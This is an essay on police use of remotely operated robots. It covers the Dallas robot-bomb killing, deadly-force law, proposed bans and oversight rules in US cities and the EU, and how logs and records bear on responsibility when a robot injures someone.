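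In a case like Dixmont, a court would now have to consider that police smashed the window before Grendell began the four-hour exchange of fire. That would not necessarily make the later explosion unreasonable, because the Supreme Court did not decide how much it matters if police helped create the danger. In a case like Dallas, considering earlier events would favour the police, since Johnson had already killed five officers.

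Courts generally ask whether force creates a substantial risk of death or serious injury, and an explosion that destroys an occupied house surely does. Police would therefore have a weak argument if they said the Dixmont explosion was not deadly force because they were aiming at a wall. They could more plausibly argue that they had reasonably expected a much smaller blast, but they would need to explain why.

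### Does the means matter?

To persuade his sergeant, Borchardt said, "We're authorized to use deadly force. That doesn't mean we have to shoot the ..." Dallas police rules allowed officers to use any available weapon when deadly force was authorized, so an officer who lost a pistol during a fight could pick up a rock.

He was right that the law does not limit police to guns. But the choice of weapon can make force unreasonable. An officer with a rifle can aim at one person and stop firing if that person surrenders, although a shot can miss. An explosion can injure everyone nearby, and nobody can stop it once it begins. The Dallas team was reluctant to fire through a wall partly because students and teachers might still have been inside the building. The same uncertainty was a reason not to use the bomb, although the team could place it near Johnson.

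In "Hands Up, Don't Shoot!", Peter Asaro (2016) raises the problem of designing robots that can apply the law on force. An officer has to judge what a person intends, whether they are a threat and whether they are surrendering. Asaro thinks these judgements are so hard to automate that he calls on researchers to stop designing robots that use violence against people. His objection is strongest when the robot makes the judgements. In Dallas, officers made them, so his arguments about automation give less reason to condemn their decision.

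His example of raised hands still applies when a human controls the robot. Before sending an armed robot, police should decide what the person can do to make it stop, how to tell them, and who will watch for that signal. A robot that approaches silently from behind a wall gives the person no chance to surrender to it. Police might reply that Johnson had hours in which he was free to surrender to Gordon.

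### An officer who is not there

The third premise is the easiest to accept, but it leads to the central objection. An officer facing a gunman may have to shoot in self-defence. If police send a robot instead, the gunman can destroy only the robot, and protecting a machine does not justify killing a person. Officers can therefore claim self-defence less often as robots protect them better.

Elizabeth Joh, a law professor, noted in *Policing Police Robots* (2016) that robots could reduce the danger to suspects as well as officers. If police can stay out of danger, it is reasonable to ask them to wait longer before using deadly force. Joh also argued that lawmakers should decide how to regulate police robots before their use spreads.

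Even if the officer operating the robot is safe, other people may still be in danger. *Garner* allows deadly force to protect them, and in Dallas many officers, including Gordon, were still close to Johnson. Brown said that without the attack, Johnson "would have hurt more officers", according to The Washington Times (2016).

The strength of this reply depends largely on whether police could have moved those officers back and kept Johnson trapped. They had already moved some behind concrete walls and put a small robot in the hallway to watch for him, which Thompson says gave them an extra second or two of warning. They might have been able to get Gordon farther away by sending in a phone. But Borchardt most feared that Johnson would escape and kill more people, and the officers had a poor view of the hallway. No one can know whether a wider perimeter would have held.

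Whether police should have killed Johnson depends on more than the number of likely deaths. Suppose waiting another hour carried a 10% chance that he would break out and kill two people. Waiting would lead to an average of 0.2 deaths from his attacks, while detonating the bomb would almost certainly kill one person, so minimising deaths would mean waiting. Most defenders of the decision would reject this calculation because Johnson was trying to murder people and his potential victims were not. This common principle of self-defence applies only if he was still a serious threat, which depends on how well police could contain him.

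Christof Heyns, a former United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, started from a stricter standard, the UN principles on police use of firearms, which permit intentional killing only when it is strictly unavoidable to protect life. He argued in *Human Rights and the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems (AWS) During Domestic Law Enforcement* (2016) that weapons without meaningful human control have no place in policing. He also thought that people should be held to a higher standard of responsibility when technology gives them more control over their use of force. On this view, a robot should make police slower to kill, because it gives them more ways to watch, talk and wait.

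The public evidence makes the Dallas decision defensible, although it does not prove that the killing was unavoidable. The case for the Dixmont explosion is much weaker. Grendell had been shooting for hours, and bullets had hit trees near several troopers, so the danger was real. But police had closed part of the road and told neighbours to leave or shelter, and there is no explanation in the complaint or police reports of why officers could not move farther back. They did not necessarily have to blow open his house to keep him contained.

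### What cities and robot makers have tried

In autumn 2022, San Francisco considered a police request for advance permission to kill with robots when there was an imminent risk of loss of life and no better option. The request followed California's AB 481, which required cities to set policies on military-style equipment. The police had 12 working robots that they could fit with explosives in an emergency, according to Carpenter (2023), in *Killer robots take on critics in a major showdown over policing*.

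In late November, the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, supported the policy in the first of two votes. After a week of public opposition, including a letter from 51 organisations, the board sent the proposal back to committee. Opponents argued the policy would lead to unnecessary violence and disproportionately affect Black and Hispanic residents. Police said the debate had become distorted and that their concern was stopping mass killings.

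San Francisco police had cited Dallas and the 2017 Las Vegas shooting, in which a gunman in a hotel room killed 58 people. Las Vegas does not support their argument much, because the gunman fired for about ten minutes and killed himself before police reached him, while the Dallas team needed 15 or 20 minutes just to devise its plan. An improvised robot bomb is more practical once police have trapped someone, but they are also most likely to have time for alternatives then.

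Oakland police raised the possibility of firing shotgun rounds from a robot. The chief dropped the idea the following month after public opposition.

In an open letter in October 2022, Boston Dynamics and five other robotics companies pledged not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots or support others in doing so. They promised to review customers' intended uses where possible, but said they did not object to existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves and enforce the law.

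The pledge would not have prevented the Dallas killing even if it had existed then, because the robot came from a manufacturer outside the group and police added the explosive themselves. Boston Dynamics apparently does not consider the disrupter kit it promotes for Spot a violation.

A city can instead pass a law against using armed robots. New York City council member Jennifer Gutiérrez introduced such a bill, the Asimov Act, on April 30, 2026. The police department already bars weapons on its robots, and Gutiérrez called the bill "a proactive approach", according to CBS News' *NYC Council member wants to ban NYPD from attempting to arm robots*.

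The New York City Council's *Prohibiting the police department from using a robot armed with a weapon* (2026) describes a bill that would bar police from using or threatening to use a robot armed with a weapon, and from using a robot in any way "substantially likely to cause physical injury". The bill was in the Committee on Public Safety in May 2026, and no vote appears to have followed.

New York's bill would cover an armed robot even if a person controlled every movement. A proposal in Atlanta is narrower. It would stop the city's police from acquiring autonomous weapons, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *‘Robots with guns’* (2026). Its sponsor, council member Liliana Bakhtiari, said that Atlanta would not have "robots with guns", but a gun that an officer aims and fires through a robot is not usually considered autonomous. If the measure uses "autonomous" in that usual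 sense, it would not cover the robots in Dallas or Dixmont.

### What a ban on likely injury would cover

The effect of New York's wording depends on how the final law defines a weapon and an injury, and how courts interpret those definitions. A reasonable reading of the summary would be:

| Use of a robot | Is it armed with a weapon? | Is it substantially likely to injure someone? |
|---|---|---|
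| Detonating an explosive beside a gunman | Yes | Yes |
| Blowing open a wall of an occupied house | Probably | Usually |
| Releasing tear gas in an occupied room | Unclear | Probably |
| Firing a disrupter at a bag in an empty lobby | Unclear | No |
| Driving a heavy robot onto a suspect | No | Yes |

Tear gas would be one of the main sources of dispute. New York's criminal law defines physical injury as impairment of physical condition or substantial pain. If that definition applied to the bill, gas in a small room would probably qualify, because it works by causing pain. It can also cause unintended harm. In Tennessee in 2011, police accidentally started a fire by sending a robot carrying tear gas into a house, according to the Bangor Daily News. A council that wants to allow gas should write an explicit exception, with conditions for its use.

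A disrupter fired at an unattended bag is unlikely to injure anyone if police have cleared the area. But some disrupters fire projectiles, so the first part of the ban could treat a robot carrying one as armed even when it is nowhere near a person, which could prevent ordinary bomb disposal. The law could exempt disrupters that police use only on objects, after moving people out of danger. The arming and firing safeguards would not be enough, because they do not stop an operator from deliberately aiming at a person.

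Pinning a suspect with an unarmed robot could break the ban. The operator in Lubbock might have broken it twice, first by releasing gas and then by driving the robot onto the wounded man. The likelihood of injury depends a great deal on which robot is used, since a large Andros is far heavier than an Avatar. Police could still use a robot to block a doorway if they kept it stationary and left the person enough room to move away.

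The wording usefully covers dangerous uses that police describe as something other than an attack. In Dixmont, the explosion was dangerous to the man behind the wall even if police intended only to open it. But someone must judge the likelihood of injury beforehand, and a commander who expects only the wall to fall may think the ban does not apply. Explicitly banning the use of a robot to detonate explosives at an occupied building would make that mistake less likely.

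The council's summary mentions no emergency exception. Under a ban without one, Dallas police could not have used the robot bomb, even if they could lawfully have shot Johnson. Supporters may accept this because the ban removes an option that police might otherwise use too readily, but people could die if officers have to approach a gunman themselves. San Francisco's proposal was meant to avoid that risk by allowing robots to kill when there was no better option. A commander would then have to judge the alternatives under pressure, perhaps with only a few minutes to test whether they would work.

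## Rules, records and responsibility

A commander with three minutes to decide whether to send a robot through a door relies on earlier choices by the people who bought the robot, wrote the rules for its use, trained the operator and decided what the robot does when it loses contact. Afterwards, an inspector or a judge who was not there may have to work out what happened.

The operator and the supervisor control the robot during an incident. Councils, inspectors, courts and the department's own managers oversee its use by setting limits beforehand and examining the evidence later. A police force can be good at control and poor at oversight, or the reverse. An operator may stop a robot within half a second but leave investigators with nothing to examine, and a force with perfect records may still fail to stop a robot before it runs into someone.

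### New York's rules

The NYPD's 4 February 2026 policy on Digidog and the department's two tracked tactical robots requires a trained operator at the scene, continuous control and approval from a supervisor in one of two specialist units. Officers may not use the robots for surveillance, routine patrol, traffic enforcement or crowd control, or to immobilise a vehicle or a suspect. The robots carry no weapons. The department does not ask a court for permission first because, it says, it uses the robots only in emergencies.

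The ban on immobilising suspects is the clearest of these rules, and anyone watching could tell whether an officer had broken it. It would have forbidden driving a robot onto a wounded man, as the operator in Lubbock did. But the department can rewrite its own rule, which is one argument for putting limits into law, as the proposed Asimov Act would.

"Continuous control" is much harder to define. An operator cannot control a robot that has lost its radio link, so the promise covers only the time when the link works. The department itself lists signal loss among the causes of falls, but the policy does not specify what a robot should do after losing contact, how long it should wait or who chooses the setting.

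Some of the safety rules also fit police work badly, because they repeat the bans in Spot's arm manual on transporting hazardous materials and on use in homes. An officer who wants to follow the policy has to guess which bans the department intends and which it only carried over from the manual.

### Why the robots needed their own policy

New York City's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act of 2020 requires the New York Police Department (NYPD) to publish an "impact and use policy" for its surveillance technologies. When the NYPD first tried the robot dog Digidog, it relied on its existing policy for situational awareness cameras. That category now consists of pole-mounted cameras and handheld scopes, according to the NYPD's *Situational Awareness Cameras* (2026). These devices cannot walk up to someone or open a door.

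New York City's Department of Investigation, which includes an inspector general for the police, objected to this grouping in 2022. It objected again in *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD (OIG-NYPD) Issues Report* (2024), which recommended a separate policy for Digidog. At a council hearing in February 2025, police committed to writing one, according to citymeetings.nyc's *NYPD's compliance with POST Act and IUP grouping practices* (2025). At the same hearing, Deputy Commissioner Michael Gerber opposed a bill that would have required separate policies. He feared that police would have to write a new policy for every minor upgrade, according to citymeetings.nyc's *NYPD's concerns and negotiations regarding Intro 480* (2025).

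The council passed an amended version that April. The New York City Council's *Local Law 56 of 2025* (2025) treats technologies as distinct if they differ in function, and its examples include "cameras attached to autonomous robots". The mayor neither signed nor vetoed the bill within 30 days. Police then had 270 days to make their policies comply. Counted from the end of the mayor's 30 days, that period ended on 4 February 2026, the date on the robot policy.

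For a new and distinct technology, police must publish a draft policy at least 90 days before using it and accept public comments for 45 days. The department's list of policies gives no separate comment period for the tactical robots, only a note that the department had "de-grouped" them from situational awareness cameras. In the robots' policy, a sentence about outside access to their data still refers to those cameras, a remnant of the old policy.

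Lawmakers wrote the POST Act to control surveillance, so it is better at revealing what a robot can see than who is steering it. Police must publish an addendum when they enhance a technology or use it in a new way, but routine software updates are exempt if they don't materially alter the technology's surveillance functions. If an update allowed Digidog to walk back by itself after losing contact, the robot could move through a building with nobody in control. Police could plausibly argue that they need not tell the public about the update because the camera sees no more than before. Local Law 56 also requires a yearly review of physical safety hazards, which might reveal such a change if the reviewers looked for it.

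### The bomb squad's robots

The NYPD list has entries for tactical robots, Throwbots and submersible robots, but none for the bomb squad's robots. The squad does have robots, and sent one to the car bomb in Times Square in 2010. The NYPD policy for Throwbots mentions bomb threats and suspicious packages, but it allows only the same two specialist units to use them, and the bomb squad is not one of those units. If the squad uses any model besides the three in the tactical policy, that model appears to have no published policy.

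On a plain reading, Local Law 56 should cover a bomb robot, because it defines surveillance technology as any police equipment capable of collecting audio, video or similar information, which includes the robot's camera. It exempts things like office equipment and parking-ticket devices. Police may withhold a product's name if disclosure would endanger officers or the public, but they must publicly explain why. A bomb squad has a reasonable case for withholding the name, since a bomb maker could exploit a known robot's limitations. The New York City Council's *Local Law 54 of 2025* (2025) also entitles the commissioner of the Department of Investigation to an itemised list of surveillance technologies on request.

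The omission matters more because bomb robots can also be sent to incidents involving people. In Florida, West Palm Beach's bomb squad has bought two robots that will also be used in SWAT operations and hostage situations, according to *Fla. Police Force Adds New Robots to Boost Bomb Squad Safety* (2026). Copying the tactical policy would not be enough for such a squad, because a statement that the robots carry no weapons does not establish when a technician may load a disrupter, who checks the aim, or whether the robot may approach a person with the disrupter on board.

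### Video that nobody keeps

New York's police do not record or keep any video, audio or sensor data from their robots, although the equipment may be able to record it, according to the policy. This is the hardest part of the policy to judge because there are strong arguments for and against it.

A robot in a standoff may film a child's bedroom, a medicine cabinet or a person in the middle of a breakdown, and in New York it does so without a court's permission. Its microphone may also pick up the neighbours. Once a recording exists, detectives can search it for evidence of unrelated offences, another agency can request it and someone can leak it. Not recording the footage would prevent this. The council was concerned enough about such risks to make police track many of their disclosures to immigration authorities.

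The robot's camera may be the only one in the room. Suppose its operator reports that a man reached for a pistol, officers outside fire through the window, and the man survives and insists that he was raising his hands. If nobody recorded the live video, which could have settled the question, only the memories of people with a strong interest in the answer remain.

If officers had gone in themselves, their body cameras would probably have recorded the same moment. Nearly 30,000 New York officers wear one, and since March 2026 the department has promised to release footage of critical incidents within 30 days, according to *New NYPD Body Camera Policy Establishes 30-Day Deadline to Release Footage* (2026). Sending a robot instead keeps the officers safe, but it also keeps their cameras out of the room. The operator's own body camera is a poor substitute, since at best it might record part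 of the tablet's screen.

The department could record the video and restrict who sees it. The robot would save an encrypted copy that neither the operator nor detectives could open. After a shooting or an injury, an independent investigator would receive the key. If nobody was hurt, used force or complained, police would delete the copy after a fixed period. That period would have to be long enough for someone in hospital or jail to find a lawyer, so 30 days may be too short.

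Keeping a sealed copy of the recording would not remove the danger to privacy, because a court could order police to open it and a later commissioner could loosen the rules. People who distrust the police may reasonably prefer that no recording exists. But after a death, the lack of a recording harms the family as much as anyone, so a sealed copy seems the better choice for calls that involve an armed person.

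### What a useful record would hold

Much of what investigators need, such as the time an operator pressed "stop", can be recorded without keeping video of a tenant's home. The policy bans keeping data from the robot but does not clearly cover the commands officers send to it, so the department could probably start saving those commands without changing its position on privacy.

Its present log records the date, time, place and purpose of each deployment, the operator and the person who authorised it. Spot can supply much of what is missing:

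| What to record | In New York's log? | What Spot can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation and purpose | Yes | Nothing; a person has to enter them |
| Operator | Yes | The account and the control lease in use |
| Commands | No | An identifier for each command, and feedback on its progress |
| Handovers | No | Changes of lease |
| Contact losses | No | Missed check-ins, if someone has set the robot to log them |
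| Stops | No | The name and state of each emergency stop |
| Faults | No | Present and past faults, with a code and severity |
| Firing steps | No | Nothing, unless the firing system reports to the robot |
| Settings in force | No | Emergency-stop endpoints and their timeouts |

Most of this information disappears unless someone saves it. Boston Dynamics tells programmers that Spot reports its condition at the moment a program requests it, so the department would need software that repeatedly requests these reports and stores them. If each report took up five kilobytes and the software requested ten per second, a six-hour standoff would produce about 1.1 gigabytes, which fits easily on a cheap memory card.

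The robot can also produce two kinds of log file about its performance, one containing recent data and the other recording from when someone requests it. Boston Dynamics intends them mainly for troubleshooting, and its support staff help customers interpret them. After an injury, police who relied on that help would be asking a company that might be sued to interpret the evidence. They could avoid this problem by immediately giving an independent investigator a copy of the file and its hash, a short code calculated from the file that would no longer match if anyone altered the file.

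The clocks used to timestamp the logs also have to agree. Suppose a robot knocks someone over at exactly ten o'clock and the operator presses "stop" one second later. If the tablet's clock is two seconds slow, the log will place the command one second before the collision, and the robot will seem to have failed to respond to it. Programs that command Spot synchronise their clocks with the robot's. A separate firing kit or police radio recorder may not, so the operator should compare its clock with the robot's at the start of a call.

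Records help inspectors only if police hand them over. When the inspector general at the New York City Department of Investigation examined police drones in 2024, police supplied deployment records from only one bureau, so the department could not assess whether flights had followed the rules. The city also expects the department to audit some three dozen policies covering more than 80 technologies every year, which its commissioner called unfeasible (Strauber (2025), in *Testimony of DOI Commissioner Jocelyn E. Strauber on the POST Act*). Her staff instead choose a few technologies each year.

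New York City police rejected a recommendation to add ways of tracking whether officers use surveillance technologies as the policies describe, according to the New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the New York City Police* (2026). The same report confirms that the police have automated their drone flight logs, which makes it difficult to argue that an automatic log for a handful of ground robots would be impractical.

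### Approval in California, warrants in Massachusetts

New York's council receives the final robot policy but does not vote on it. California gives elected officials more power. Under AB 481, remotely piloted ground vehicles count as military equipment, and city police need the council's approval to buy or use them. Police must publish their proposed policy at least 30 days before a public hearing. The council may approve the equipment only if, among other conditions, no reasonable alternative would keep officers and civilians as safe.

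The council decides each year whether to renew its approval. Before it does, police must report how they used the equipment, what it cost, what complaints they received, and any violations of the policy and how they responded. They must also hold a public meeting. San Francisco's reversal on robots that kill shows that council votes can change what police are allowed to do.

The yearly report is less detailed. If it shows that police used robots 40 times, twice as often as the year before, and received two complaints, councillors can ask why use doubled. It would not show whether a robot started moving before or after its operator lost contact on a particular night. California's system works well for deciding whether police should have a robot, but it needs an incident log to show what happened on a call.

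In 2023, Massachusetts state Senator Michael Moore and Representative Lindsay Sabadosa filed a bill that would ban mounting weapons on robots, with exceptions that include bomb disposal. It would also require police to get a warrant to send a robot onto private property wherever an officer would need one to enter. Boston Dynamics and the state's branch of the American Civil Liberties Union supported the bill, which does not appear to have become law.

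The warrant rule would require police to count sending a robot inside as an entry. It would change little during a typical standoff, because an emergency that lets officers enter without a warrant would also let them send in a robot. It would matter more when there is no emergency and detectives want to use a robot to look inside a house.

### What European law requires

European police robots fall under several laws that were not written for them. Police in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, for example, own a Spot robot and sent it into a burnt-out apartment building in Essen in 2022. An EU directive on police data, which Germany has written into its own law, requires police to assess high-risk uses of personal data beforehand and to log who consulted or disclosed the data, and when. Those logs could identify the officer who opened a stored video, but not the one who was driving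 the robot. The directive does not require police to publish the assessment or ask a council for approval.

The human oversight duty in the EU's AI Act probably does not apply to a robot that an officer simply drives. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. A tracked robot that turns joystick signals into motor commands does not do this. Spot's software may qualify, depending on how much of its walking and perception relies on learned models.

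Even then, the duty applies only to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Its list of high-risk police uses includes lie detectors and tools for judging the reliability of evidence, but not driving a robot into a building. Adding face or emotion recognition could bring the robot's software onto the list. As adopted in 2024, the Act also classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in certain products that require outside certification. Lawmakers have since amended the Act, so a manufacturer would have to check the current version of this rule.

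A high-risk system must let people understand its limits, override it and stop it safely. It must also log events automatically, and police would have to keep those logs for at least six months. An amending law has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

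The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, deals more directly with movement. It does not cover machines specially designed for military or police purposes. A purpose-built bomb-disposal vehicle may therefore be exempt, but Spot, which Boston Dynamics sells mainly to industry, probably is not. A remote-controlled mobile machine must stop automatically if the driver loses control or if an expected signal (a heartbeat) fails to arrive in time.

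Further rules apply to autonomous mobile machines, which can travel and work safely without an operator's constant involvement. Where such a machine needs a supervisor, that person must receive enough information to follow what it is doing and must be able to remotely stop it, restart it or send it to a safe position. The machine may operate only when this supervisory function is active.

A robot under joystick control would normally fall outside the rules on supervision. It is less clear whether the rules cover automatic return after lost contact, because the robot then walks unsupervised. If regulators treated the return as an autonomous mode, it would be hard to reconcile with the requirement for an active supervisor. A robot that sat down when it lost contact would avoid this problem. Police who want automatic return should ask the manufacturer how it interprets the rule before they buy.

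### Who answers for a broken wrist

Suppose a police technician prepares a robot for a tunnel exercise in March. To save time, the technician shortens the wait before automatic return from 30 seconds to five, and forgets to change it back. In September, an operator takes the robot to a standoff in an apartment block and switches automatic return on. The robot loses contact in a hallway while officers are leading a tenant out behind it. After five seconds it turns and walks back at 0.9 metres per second. Seven seconds and about six metres later, it knocks the tenant down and breaks her wrist. Contact returns at that moment, so the robot would not have moved if the wait had still been 30 seconds.

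The operator did not command the movement and could not have stopped it, so blaming the operator would require evidence of an earlier or different failure. Investigators would need to check whether the tablet displayed the five-second setting and whether the squad's checklist included checking it. They would also need training records to see whether anyone had taught the operator what the setting does. The operator had up to 12 seconds to warn the officers by radio. Whether that was realistic depends on when the tablet showed that contact had been lost, so investigators would need the tablet's log and the radio recording on the same clock.

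The supervisor did not make a mistake merely by approving the robot's use. A finding against them would be stronger if they knew that automatic return was on and still let officers bring a tenant along the robot's return path. The briefing, the radio traffic and the officers' positions would be the evidence for this. A supervisor who had never heard of automatic return might have a good excuse, but the department would have no good excuse for putting that person in charge of robots.

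The technician may have chosen a sensible value for an empty tunnel, but was wrong to leave it in place without telling anyone. Proving this requires a record of the account that made the change, the date, and the old and new values. If the squad shares one password, the record won't show who changed the setting.

On these facts, the department probably bears the largest share of responsibility, because its robot went from an exercise to a live call with a setting nobody had checked for six months. Investigators would look for a written procedure for restoring settings, proof that anyone followed it, and reports of earlier near misses. If a robot had walked unexpectedly in training without hurting anyone, that would be strong evidence against the department, because it would then have known of the danger.

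The tenant would have difficulty bringing a federal civil rights claim under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable seizures. In *Brower v. County of Inyo* (1989), the Supreme Court held that a seizure requires police to stop someone by means they intentionally applied. Nobody meant the robot to touch her. She would more likely sue for negligence under state law, where government immunity rules vary.

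Spot's software is supposed to steer around obstacles, so the manufacturer may also bear some responsibility. If the robot's data showed that its cameras were working but the software still treated the space where the tenant stood as clear, that would point to a design fault, particularly if other customers had reported similar collisions. If one camera had failed and the tablet had displayed a warning, investigators would turn back to the operator's actions. They would also need the software version and the manual in force that day, since a clear warning in the manual about people in the return path would help the company's defence.

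Several of these findings could be true together, and a court might divide the damages. Investigators using a log like New York's would learn who operated the robot and who authorised the deployment, but nothing about the technician's change, the loss of contact or what the robot detected. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how the nearest human operator can take the blame for a system they had little control over. The inquiry may stop at the officer who was holding the tablet unless there is a record of settings and contact losses, which the tenant's lawyer could use to trace the broken wrist back to March.
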